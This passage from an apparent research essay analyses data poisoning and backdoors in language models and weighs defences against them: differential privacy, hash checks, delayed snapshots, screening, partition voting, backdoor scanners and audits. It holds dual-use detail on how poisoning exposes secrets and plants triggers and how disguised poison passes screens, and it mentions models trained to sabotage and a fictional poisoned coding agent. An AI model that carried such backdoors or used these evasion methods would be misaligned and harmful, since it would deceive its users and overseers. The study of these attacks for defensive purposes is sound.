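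In a test on 250 photographs, adding eight mislabelled copies of each raised the share of training images detected from 7% to 59%, with the false-alarm rate held at 0.1%. Eight copies made up about 0.03% of the training set. The photographs that had been hardest to detect became much easier to detect, so people with unremarkable records can't assume they are safe.

Tramèr and colleagues also hid a six-digit number in a language model's training text. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it without poisoning, but only 230 with 64 poisoned sentences in the text.

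More recent attacks make models write out such secrets directly. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* by Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), the attacker knows the form of a record, such as a sentence giving a named person's social security number, but has never seen the number. The attacker adds records of the same form with false numbers to the training data. These raise the model's loss on numbers close to the real one, so training can fit the real record only by memorising it exactly.

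The researchers fine-tuned nine models on data containing 100 invented secrets, with 100 poisoned records for each. They counted a secret as strongly exposed if the model had a better than even chance of writing it when given the preceding text. With poisoning, 54% of secrets were strongly exposed in the smallest model and at least 98% in the three Llama models, compared with at most 1% without it. Using 500 or 1,000 poisoned records for a secret worked less well than using 100.

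The models were trained on the data 20 times, with many chances to memorise it, so the results apply more to repeated fine-tuning than to pretraining. In federated learning, one malicious participant out of ten could also expose other participants' secrets. Encrypting the updates would not prevent this, because the secrets leak from the finished model.

### Differential privacy

The main reply to these attacks is differential privacy, a method of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. If D and D′ are any two data sets that differ by one record, and A is any set of possible outcomes of training, the guarantee is

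P(A with D) ≤ e^ε × P(A with D′) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 2, including a person's record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. To achieve this, the developer limits how much each example can change the parameters in a training step, then adds random noise to the combined change.

Differential privacy's guarantee for a single record holds whatever the rest of the data contains, so Tramèr and colleagues expect it to stop their attack no matter how much poisoned data is added. It does not stop a company from selling its raw records or an agent from reading public posts.

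Differential privacy is much better at protecting one person's record than at stopping a group of poisoned ones. It limits the influence of any one poisoned record, but an attacker can add many. For k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(k × ε). With ε = 2 and 250 poisoned documents, that is e^500, which is too large to be a useful limit. The noise might still weaken a backdoor in practice, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it.

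*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model pretrained with ε of at most 2. Its developers tested about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, though they did detect it in every ordinary model in the same family. But the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the newer Gemma 3 model of the same size. Part of that gap may come from VaultGemma's older design.

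VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents could appear in its training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the factor of 7.4 grows to about 1.2 million. A fact about someone that appears on many different pages has similarly weak protection.

A large collection helps to reduce the cost of differential privacy. The developer adds the noise to the combined effect of a whole batch, so its effect on the average shrinks as the batch grows. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each. Fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports these accuracy figures for Llama 3.2 1B:

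| Privacy setting | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ε = 8 | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| ε = 5 | 76.0% | 47.2% |
| ε = 3 | 75.3% | 46.2% |

Most of the loss came from using differential privacy at all, and reducing ε from 8 to 3 added only about two points. The loss was largest on the harder task. With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%.

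Al Mamun and colleagues confirmed that training with differential privacy stopped their poisoned model from writing out a secret. They then tried to identify the secret by ranking possible numbers by how sharply the model's loss rose around each one, and claimed that this gets past differential privacy. But the real number ranked first only in runs with so little noise that ε was infinite, which provides no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it ranked in the top 100 but not the top 50. The added privacy also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 4.81 in that run compared with 0.71 in the run with the least noise.

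## Which defences keep up with volume

The fifth premise of the argument from volume is that checking takes more work as the collection grows. This is true for human reviewers, who need twice as long to read twice as many documents. Software also takes twice as long, but a developer who collects more text also spends more on training.

Of the roughly 6 × N × D operations needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, about a third go on reading the text and the rest on working out how to adjust the parameters. A separate checking model with n parameters only has to read, so

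cost of checking / cost of training = (2 × n × D) / (6 × N × D) = n / (3 × N)

The amount of text, D, cancels out, so a checker as large as the model would add a third to the training compute at any scale. A checker with one billion parameters would add about 0.3% for a model with 100 billion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger is trained on ten times as much text, so the same checker would add only about 0.03%. The real shares are higher, because developers have to screen the raw crawl, which is many times larger than the finished training set.

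Automatic checking is therefore affordable. It can still fail if it catches less poison as the collection grows, or discards too much good data.

### Hashes for images

Split-view poisoning works because nobody compares the image a developer downloads with the one the maintainer saw. A cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file, makes the comparison easy because changing even one pixel changes the hash. The maintainer publishes each image's hash beside its address, and the developer's software discards any download whose hash doesn't match.

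The usual hash, SHA-256, takes up 32 bytes. Hashes for five billion images take up 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the images need. Checking images against their hashes works as well in a large collection as in a small one, because every image has its own hash.

Only two of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues studied, PubFig and FaceScrub, originally published hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B began publishing hashes too. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the download requests they had logged, but the check protects only developers who turn it on.

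A hash check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of CC-3M with what was at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, although $1,000 worth of expired domains covered only about 0.08% of the collection. Resizing or recompressing a picture is enough to cause a mismatch, so the loss depends on the age of a collection rather than its size.

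A perceptual hash avoids the problem by giving similar numbers to images that look alike. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on one. Even a strict hash shows only that the image is the one the maintainer recorded, which may already have been poisoned.

### Random and delayed snapshots

Frontrunning works because an attacker can predict when Wikipedia's program will copy an article. If the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker would have to guess when. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a malicious edit would be online for about a tenth of that period. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the random order would protect 89.5% of articles, if the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from other accounts.

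The remaining 10.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% success rate they estimated for well-timed edits under the present system. The 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, while the 2.5-hour average behind the 10.5% is raised by a minority of edits that stay up for a long time. About half disappear within five minutes, so it is uncertain how much random ordering would help.

A delay has a clearer benefit. Wikipedia could copy an article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections made by trusted moderators. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would reduce the share of malicious edits missed from 50% to 10%. The delay is the same however many articles there are, but its value depends on having enough editors to watch them. It helps less with neglected articles and smaller languages, and it doesn't help with false edits that look right to an editor.

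Carlini and colleagues recommended both changes to Wikipedia, but they found no equivalent for Common Crawl. An archive of the whole web has no moderators and no agreed correct version of each page, and legitimate pages can change completely between visits. They raise the idea of trusting a caption only if many websites pair it with the same image. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule would also discard legitimate material that appears in only one place, which is a large part of what a developer gains by collecting more data.

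### Filtering by source

Ordinary quality filters remove planted text mostly by accident, because they score whole pages and check for poor writing rather than falsehood. Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it, is a more useful basis for filtering. Graf and colleagues suggest having the program that extracts a page's text remove comments, or filter them more strictly than the article above them. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls of the same page to find new comments, which are riskier.

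These checks take about the same amount of work per page however large the crawl is, apart from the storage needed for earlier copies. Nobody has tested how much poison they would remove. They would also miss an attacker who writes whole articles on a site they own, since the owner and the author are then the same person.

Website operators can block some planted comments before a crawler arrives. WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages with comment systems that Graf and colleagues found. A change to its default settings, such as requiring an account or limiting how fast one visitor can post, could therefore affect much of the web at once. The effort needed to make such a change would barely depend on how much text AI developers collect.

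### Rewriting the text

As Graf and colleagues found, having a language model rewrite web pages removes nearly all planted gibberish but leaves most planted claims. Their full results, from a model that rephrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, were:

| What they looked for after rewriting | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Harmful answer to a question | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
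| Trigger attached to a harmful question | 6.7% |
| Gibberish following a trigger | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of the user's question | 1.0% |

The rewriting model preserved the meaning of the text but dropped meaningless strings. This breaks many backdoors, because a model trained on a harmful answer without its trigger doesn't learn to connect the two. For the trigger to survive in 250 documents, an attacker would need to get about 3,700 past the filters, compared with about 380 for a claim about a company to survive in as many. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a person's name, would probably survive more often than the meaningless string used in this test.

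The compute needed for rewriting grows in proportion to the amount of text, as it does for a checking model. The effect of rewriting on each document doesn't depend on how many others there are.

### Screening a billion documents

Suppose a screen catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a collection of one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 248 poisoned documents and one million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 would be poisoned.

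The developer can discard all the flagged documents without knowing which are poisoned. This removes 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Reviewing the flagged documents by hand would be impractical. At one a minute, it would take a full-time reviewer about eight years, and the reviewer would have to recognise a poisoned document after thousands of harmless ones.

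With ten billion documents and the same 250 poisoned ones, the screen would still miss two or three of the poisoned documents and discard 0.1% of the data. False alarms would rise tenfold, but that matters only if somebody has to read them. The discarded 0.1% may not be a random sample, however. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that filters tend to erase the experiences of marginalised groups, and a screen could easily flag unusual dialects or rare languages.

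The catch rate matters far more than the false alarms:

| Share of poison the screen catches | Documents an attacker must plant for 250 to remain |
|---|---|
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 6% | 266 |

Developers can measure a screen's detection rate only on poisoned data they already have. If a screen catches 99% of the poisoned data from published attacks, they still can't know whether it would catch 99% or 6% of the poisoned data from a new one.

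Some detectors also get worse when some labels have far more examples than others. They look for examples that stand out from others with the same label, which is difficult if a label has very few examples. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested three such detectors on pictures of handwritten digits. The detectors caught between 62% and 99% of the poisoned images when the most common label had twice as many images as the rarest, but at most 0.1% when it had 200 times as many. A collection that grows mainly by adding more of what is already common could therefore become harder to screen.

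Lin and colleagues propose an alternative that tests each image separately. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much a model's answer changes, because a trigger tends to hold the answer steady. Detection is guaranteed under certain conditions, and the method worked much better on uneven data. But it needs a set of images known to be clean and a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor, so the developer has to train once before screening.

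### Poison that passes the screen

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two screens for poisoned data. One looked for unusual word frequencies, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor data set. But when the researchers tried fine-tuning data designed to make a model favour a chosen person, religion or country, the same kinds of screen caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of it, no better than the rate at which they flagged clean data.

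The model judging the examples did little better when the researchers told it how the attack worked and what the target was. After this screening, GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining data still named Catholicism in answer to 66% of questions about its favourites, compared with 64% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure to 44%. None of the 11 defences the researchers tested, including a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, reliably stopped the attack. They did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned examples.

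Clean data dilutes this poison, but not the 250-document backdoors. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. A dishonest supplier of a whole fine-tuning set could arrange that, but someone posting comments on the web could not. The backdoors that need few documents have mostly used strange strings or gibberish, which a screen has a better chance of catching. No experiment described here combines a small, fixed number of poisoned examples with a near-zero detection rate, though the results don't rule it out.

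Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers don't want. Developers need to screen the final mixture as well as its parts, since the poisoned lists that Clarke and colleagues studied had almost no effect until they were mixed with clean lists.

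### Splitting the data and voting

A screen can't guarantee anything about an attack nobody has seen. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, devised a method that can, for models that sort inputs into categories:

1. A program assigns each training example to one of k groups, using only the example's own content.
2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each group.
3. To classify a new input, all k models vote, and the most popular answer wins.

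An inserted example ends up in only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 700 for "dog", 200 for "fish" and the rest for other animals. The most damaging thing one poisoned example can do is move a vote from "dog" to "fish", which narrows the gap of 500 by two. After 249 such changes the count is 451 to 449, and "dog" still wins. In general,

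number of inserted examples tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one and inserting another.

The guarantee holds whether or not the defender can recognise the poison or knows the attacker's aim. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't have fooled the models without poisoning. Robust rules for combining device updates similarly aim to limit the effect of any one participant.

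The number of poisoned examples the vote can tolerate varies greatly with the task. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. The same guarantee held against 20 for a set of German traffic signs, and against nine for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Splitting the data leaves each model with few examples, which are enough to learn to recognise handwritten digits but often too few for an animal such as a frog.

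More data helps this defence. If each model needs a certain number of examples to be accurate, a collection ten times larger can support ten times as many models. The vote of 700 to 200 becomes 7,000 to 2,000, and the number of poisoned examples the defence tolerates rises from about 250 to about 2,500. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a collection of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n, and that no method can improve on this defence by more than a constant factor.

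This applies only when the extra data is relevant to the question. If just four documents in the collection mention a small roofing firm, at most four of the 1,000 models were trained on anything about it. The rest answer without any information about the firm, so the vote may be close, and a few planted documents could decide the result.

The method doesn't suit large language models well, mainly because their abilities come from training one model on a great deal of text. Splitting Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens into 1,000 groups would leave 15 billion for each, enough to train a model with 750 million parameters under the Chinchilla rule. The developer would have 1,000 weak models instead of one strong one, and voting wouldn't add abilities that none of them had learned. Voting is also awkward for open-ended text, because two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words. The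 models could vote on each token, but all 1,000 would have to run every time.

A developer could split only the fine-tuning data and start every model from the same pretrained one. That would make each model more capable, but a backdoor from pretraining would then be in all of them and could control every vote. Differential privacy offers a guarantee without voting, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful against 250 poisoned documents.

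### Looking for backdoors after training

A developer can also examine the finished model. The work this takes depends on the size of the model and the number of tests, not on how much text the model was trained on. A company that downloads someone else's model may have no other choice, because it never sees the training data.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner that detects backdoors in models anyone can download. The scanner relies on models memorising some of their poisoned examples. It prompts the model to generate text, finds recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, among models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 with backdoors that produced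 a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner did less well when the backdoor's output varied, as with insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

The scanner relies on memorised text, which could make rare poison hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on a model with a backdoor that makes it write obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 short passages that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. At that rate, finding ten related passages would take about 5,000 passages.

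*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that examines a fine-tuned model's parameters without running the model, which might do something harmful. From a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the method can often pick out one of the trigger's tokens as its top candidate. However, the researchers also attacked their own method and found that an attacker who knows about it can hide the signal during training without weakening the backdoor.

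Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also reveal what it learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers measured how fine-tuning on a narrow subject had changed a model's internal activity on the first few tokens of random text. When they added that difference to the model's activity as it generated text, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. The comparison requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model, which may not exist if the poison was in the pretraining data.

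Another approach is to detect when a backdoor activates, without first finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple detector, reading a model's internal activity, ranked cases where the model was about to misbehave above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and backdoors that arise in other ways may leave a different signal.

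Detecting that a trigger has activated a behaviour doesn't necessarily make it possible to stop that behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but turning them off rarely prevented the switch. Turning off some other features, in the part of the network that carries information from layer to layer, could suppress it. Detection alone is enough for an operator who only needs to block a suspicious request.

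Audits test a model's behaviour more broadly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag the other two, but those three had not been trained to hide their behaviour. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, direct questioning raised suspicion about every model with an open preference, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

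### Official guidance

Government guidance concentrates on integrity and provenance. NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, whose guidance is voluntary, lists defences such as cleaning the training data, using training methods that tolerate some poisoned data, and inspecting finished models, and warns about their limits. For data downloaded from the web, NIST recommends the hash check that Carlini and colleagues proposed.

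In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the non-binding guidance *AI Data Security* with their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, and control who can change it. It covers split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and recommends that companies using someone else's model ask the developer for assurances about the training data.

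Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. The article names data poisoning but sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no method.

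## Whether volume favours the attacker or the defender

The offence-defence balance is the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. If developers had to spend $10 on checking data for every $1 someone spent on poisoning it, the balance would be 10:1 in the attacker's favour. The idea comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use the inverse ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces defending it.

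Whether volume favours the attacker or the defender depends on the kind of attack, the attacker's aim and who the opponents are. A large collection of data could favour an attacker planting a backdoor in a language model, and also a defender operating a traffic map on a busy road. The balance can also shift as both sides spend more, even if their spending grows at the same rate.

### When both sides spend more

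Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that growth in spending often helps attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers and users of the software don't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each at random. The number that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

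A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, but when both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion behaves similarly, because a small defending army leaves gaps along a border that a large enough one closes.

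They give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

1. Full protection of any one point stops an attack there.
2. A defender who spends enough can fully protect every point.
3. A defender who spends less leaves gaps that an attacker can use.
4. Getting through at one point is enough for some success, and an attacker who gets through nowhere fails.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, since interceptors fired in huge numbers would interfere with each other. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, with a 90% chance of stopping it. If the attack grows from ten missiles to a hundred and the defender keeps pace, the number of hits rises from one to ten on average, so higher spending on both sides only helps the attacker.

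Data poisoning fits the pattern poorly because Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes a fixed number of flaws, while a growing dataset keeps adding places to attack. If the attacker and defender each find five flaws out of ten, the attacker is left with 2.5 on average. If each finds five out of a hundred, the attacker is left with 4.75, because the defender has covered a much smaller share of the system. A developer who collects more data therefore has to check more of it to maintain the same protection.

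Checking a document also doesn't guarantee finding the poison in it. A hash check stops a swapped image, so split-view poisoning meets the first condition. But Draganov and colleagues tested screens that checked every example and still missed nearly all the disguised poison. That is closer to missile defence, where an attacker who fires twice as many missiles gets twice as many through.

The fourth condition does not hold, which favours the defender. A single poisoned document in a pretraining set usually achieves nothing, whereas a single unknown flaw may be enough to break into a computer. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. A developer can therefore miss dozens of poisoned documents without harm.

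### What security writers expected

Most writers on AI and security ask more broadly whether AI does more to help people break into computer systems or to protect them. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, come closer than most to the argument from volume. They warn that attackers could poison the training data machine learning depends on, that the Internet of Things gives cyberattacks more physical targets, and that AI used for defence can add new points of attack.

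However, they write about the need for high-quality data, not for large amounts of it. They also apply the term "data poisoning" to hacking or deceiving a weapons system already in use, which is not poisoning as defined here. They expect some gains for defence, such as better detection of unusual network activity, and describe AI's effect on nuclear security as "largely theoretical". Their article supports the view that training data is a weak point, but it doesn't show that larger datasets are more vulnerable. Johnson (2019) had already concluded in *The AI-cyber nexus* that AI would complicate cyber defence, but that article is also about the risk to nuclear forces.

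In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2018) expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. He argued that attackers already had the speed and scale of computers, while defenders still relied on people to tell real attacks from false alarms. People are slow, get bored and are bad at analysing large amounts of data, so defenders had more to gain from automation. He added that many of his details were probably wrong and that AI might bring new asymmetries nobody could foresee.

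He didn't discuss poisoning, but his argument partly applies to it. Software can read a billion documents, which human reviewers can't, but it is not yet good at judging what it reads, which he thought people did well. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) predicted that integrity would become the most important security property of data on a decentralised web, ahead of confidentiality and availability.

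Large data sets can also help defenders. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that models for detecting intrusions improve with more training data, so security companies that gather data from thousands of clients should benefit most. But *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that adversaries could poison shared collections of malicious software to weaken the products trained on them.

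More recent work is cautious about saying which side has the overall advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), by Andrew Lohn, collects arguments on both sides and considers how better AI might change each. CSET's summary of the paper concludes there is "no single answer". GCSP's *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* (2026) finds a short-term advantage for offence that good governance could partly reverse. Both are about cyber conflict in general, so neither settles whether large data volumes favour the attacker or the defender.

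### A simple cost model

Suppose an attacker needs k poisoned documents in the finished training set. Each attempt costs a and has a probability p of getting in. The developer checks all M documents in the collection at a cost of c each. Then

attacker's cost = a × k / p

defender's cost = c × M

balance = defender's cost / attacker's cost = (c × M × p) / (a × k)

If the collection grows tenfold and nothing else changes, M is ten times larger and the balance moves tenfold in the attacker's favour.

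By the estimate of Graf and colleagues, an attacker would have to post about 6,500 comments to get 250 documents into a training set. The prices in this example are invented, but they show how the costs grow:

| | One billion documents | Ten billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker posts 6,500 comments at 10 cents each | $650 | $650 |
| Developer pays people 10 cents to read each document | $100 million | $1 billion |
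| Developer runs a small model that checks 1,000 documents for a cent | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Reading a sample takes less work than reading everything, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that a small amount of poison becomes harder to find by sampling as collections grow. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. With the same 250 in a collection of a billion, a sample of that size has a 0.25% chance.

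The tenfold shift depends on the other quantities staying the same, and they may not:

| What else happens when the collection grows tenfold | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | 10 times higher | 10 times worse for the defender |
| The inclusion probability falls to a tenth | 10 times higher | 10 times higher | Unchanged |
| Each check becomes ten times cheaper | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
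| Both | 10 times higher | Unchanged | 10 times better for the defender |

A planted comment's chance of being included depends on how the developer got the extra text. Crawling more sites with the same filters leaves that chance about the same. Loosening the filters to keep more of each crawl raises it, so the attacker gains from both the extra text and the higher chance of inclusion. Stricter filters lower it.

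The extra places to plant text that Souly and colleagues warn about probably matter less, because attackers already have plenty. If 3.4% of the roughly two billion pages in a monthly crawl accept comments, an attacker has 68 million pages to choose from and needs about 6,500.

Automation makes each check much cheaper, but the model above leaves out how well the checks work. A screen that catches 99% of the poison would force the attacker to post 650,000 comments, raising the cost from $650 to $65,000. One that catches 6% would raise it to only about $690. Either screen costs the developer $10,000 for the smaller collection and $100,000 for the same protection in the larger one. Growth therefore moves the balance towards the attacker even with automated checks.

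Even a large difference in cost doesn't necessarily decide who wins, though. A developer who spends $100 million on training can easily afford $100,000 for screening, which takes up a smaller share of the budget as models grow, and a government that wants a backdoor can easily afford $65,000. At these prices, money may limit an attacker less than the difficulty of posting 650,000 comments without being noticed.

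The model also includes only one attacker and one developer. The same planted comments can reach every developer who uses the crawl, while each developer pays for a separate screen. But one screen works against all the attackers whose poison it can recognise. Developers could each spend less if they shared the cost of screening a common archive.

A developer can also use less data. Removing all comments would cut the chance that this attack's text enters the training data to almost nothing, with no need to tell good comments from bad. The model would lose whatever it could have learned from the comments, though that loss is probably small for a developer with trillions of words of English. However, an attacker could then switch to another route, such as buying expired domains.

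### Who has to move first

An attacker who poisons training data has to act before the developer does. Once a crawler has copied a planted page, the attacker can't change that copy, while the developer can search it again years later with better tools and test the finished model. Souly and colleagues make this argument to explain why publishing their results should help defenders more than attackers. They had a reason to favour that conclusion, but the argument is sound for any developer who keeps the training data. The search helps less if someone has already used the backdoor.

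The attacker also gets little feedback. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and can't see the developer's code, data or model parameters. In 2004, Graham-Cumming could send 10,000 emails and learn which ones had passed a spam filter. Someone who plants text for pretraining may wait months for the next model, and if the backdoor doesn't work, they can't tell whether filtering, training or post-training stopped it.

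An attacker can get some of this missing information from published filters. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, the defender gains if both sides use similar tools, because both find the same flaws and the defender fixes them. With poisoning, a shared tool could help the attacker, who can test a document against the filter before planting it. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run public filters this way, though the filters in their tests weren't designed to find poison. A detector designed to find it might be more useful to the developer if it stayed secret.

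The defender mostly loses these advantages when a system reads data while in use. A propagandist can publish a page, ask a chatbot about it and rewrite the page if the answer isn't the one they wanted. A power grid operator has to act on readings within moments and can't wait for a better detector. Input manipulation and false data injection therefore favour the attacker on timing, although their effects are usually easier to undo.

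Attackers can also choose their route. A developer who delays Wikipedia snapshots and checks image hashes is still exposed to planted comments, dishonest contractors and false feedback, and an attacker needs only one of these to work.

### The cost of repair

Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison from a pretrained model may mean training it again from the start. For a model like Llama 3 70B, retraining would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, even though the poison might have been only a few thousand comments. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) likewise argues that attackers can often cause damage with few resources, while defenders need far more to detect it, check what it affected and restore the system. It adds that methods for removing specific knowledge from a trained model are still immature.

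A backdoor is much easier to remove if the developer knows what it does and can train against it, as Souly and colleagues did with the backdoor that made a model switch to German. A developer who knows only that some of the data was poisoned may have to retrain the model or accept the risk.

Fixing the model also doesn't fix what it has already produced. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack in 2028, in which a poisoned coding agent adds subtle security flaws to software for nine months before anyone notices. Its developer could replace the agent, but companies and governments would have to rewrite the code because they couldn't tell which parts were safe. The backdoor in this scenario is far more sophisticated than any in the pretraining experiments so far, but a simpler one would also leave output to repair.

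### Which defender

Defenders reach Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which defence gains the advantage, only if they keep spending. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that many organisations don't. They contrast a few "leading-edge" companies, which treat security as essential, with a much larger group of "trailing-edge" organisations that rely on old software and understaffed security teams. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

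Large AI laboratories are the defenders most able to benefit from volume. They have enough text to discard anything suspicious, enough computing power to screen the rest, and staff who can investigate a strange result. They can also keep their filters secret. Their main weakness is that many people and companies rely on each model, so a successful attack on one model is unusually valuable to an attacker.

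An open-data project has less money than a commercial laboratory and publishes its methods. If it also publishes the finished training set, attackers can check whether their text got in, feedback they lack with a commercial laboratory. But outsiders can also search the set for poison, as researchers did when they found a tarpit page in FineWeb. Openness helps the defender only if enough people search, and a poisoned document they miss can affect every model trained on the set.

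Developers working in languages with little text can't discard much of it. Removing several hundred suspicious articles might make a negligible difference in English but eliminate a large part of what exists on a subject in a smaller language. Smaller languages also have fewer editors watching the sources, and Carlini and colleagues found that most of the smaller Wikipedia editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one. Checking a sample is more effective in a small collection, if the developer has reviewers who know the language and the subject. Because the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor is nearly the same whatever the size of the dataset, having less clean text may not make planting one much easier, but fewer accurate documents will contradict a false claim.

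A small operator of connected devices, such as a water company with a few hundred sensors, is more likely to resemble Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge group. Murphy and Stone argue that many such organisations have escaped attack because skilled attackers had more valuable uses for their time, and that AI will remove this protection by reducing the effort each attack takes. The operator's advantage is that it has few enough sensors to know each one individually. It can protect the most important sensors and compare the others with them, which may help more than adding another thousand cheap devices.

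Small operators increasingly use models that others have trained. They benefit from the developer's checks without paying for them, but their systems also contain any backdoor those checks missed.

### Why there are so few confirmed attacks

Researchers have demonstrated many ways to poison a model, but there is hardly any confirmed case of an outsider maliciously poisoning the pretraining data of a major one. Hershkovitz concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases. They provide uneven support:

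| Case | What happened | Evidence of a real attack on a major model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users led Microsoft's chatbot to post offensive messages | A real attack, but through conversations with users and not pretraining |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers showed how outsiders could alter the collections | None, because the researchers planted no poison in the live sources |
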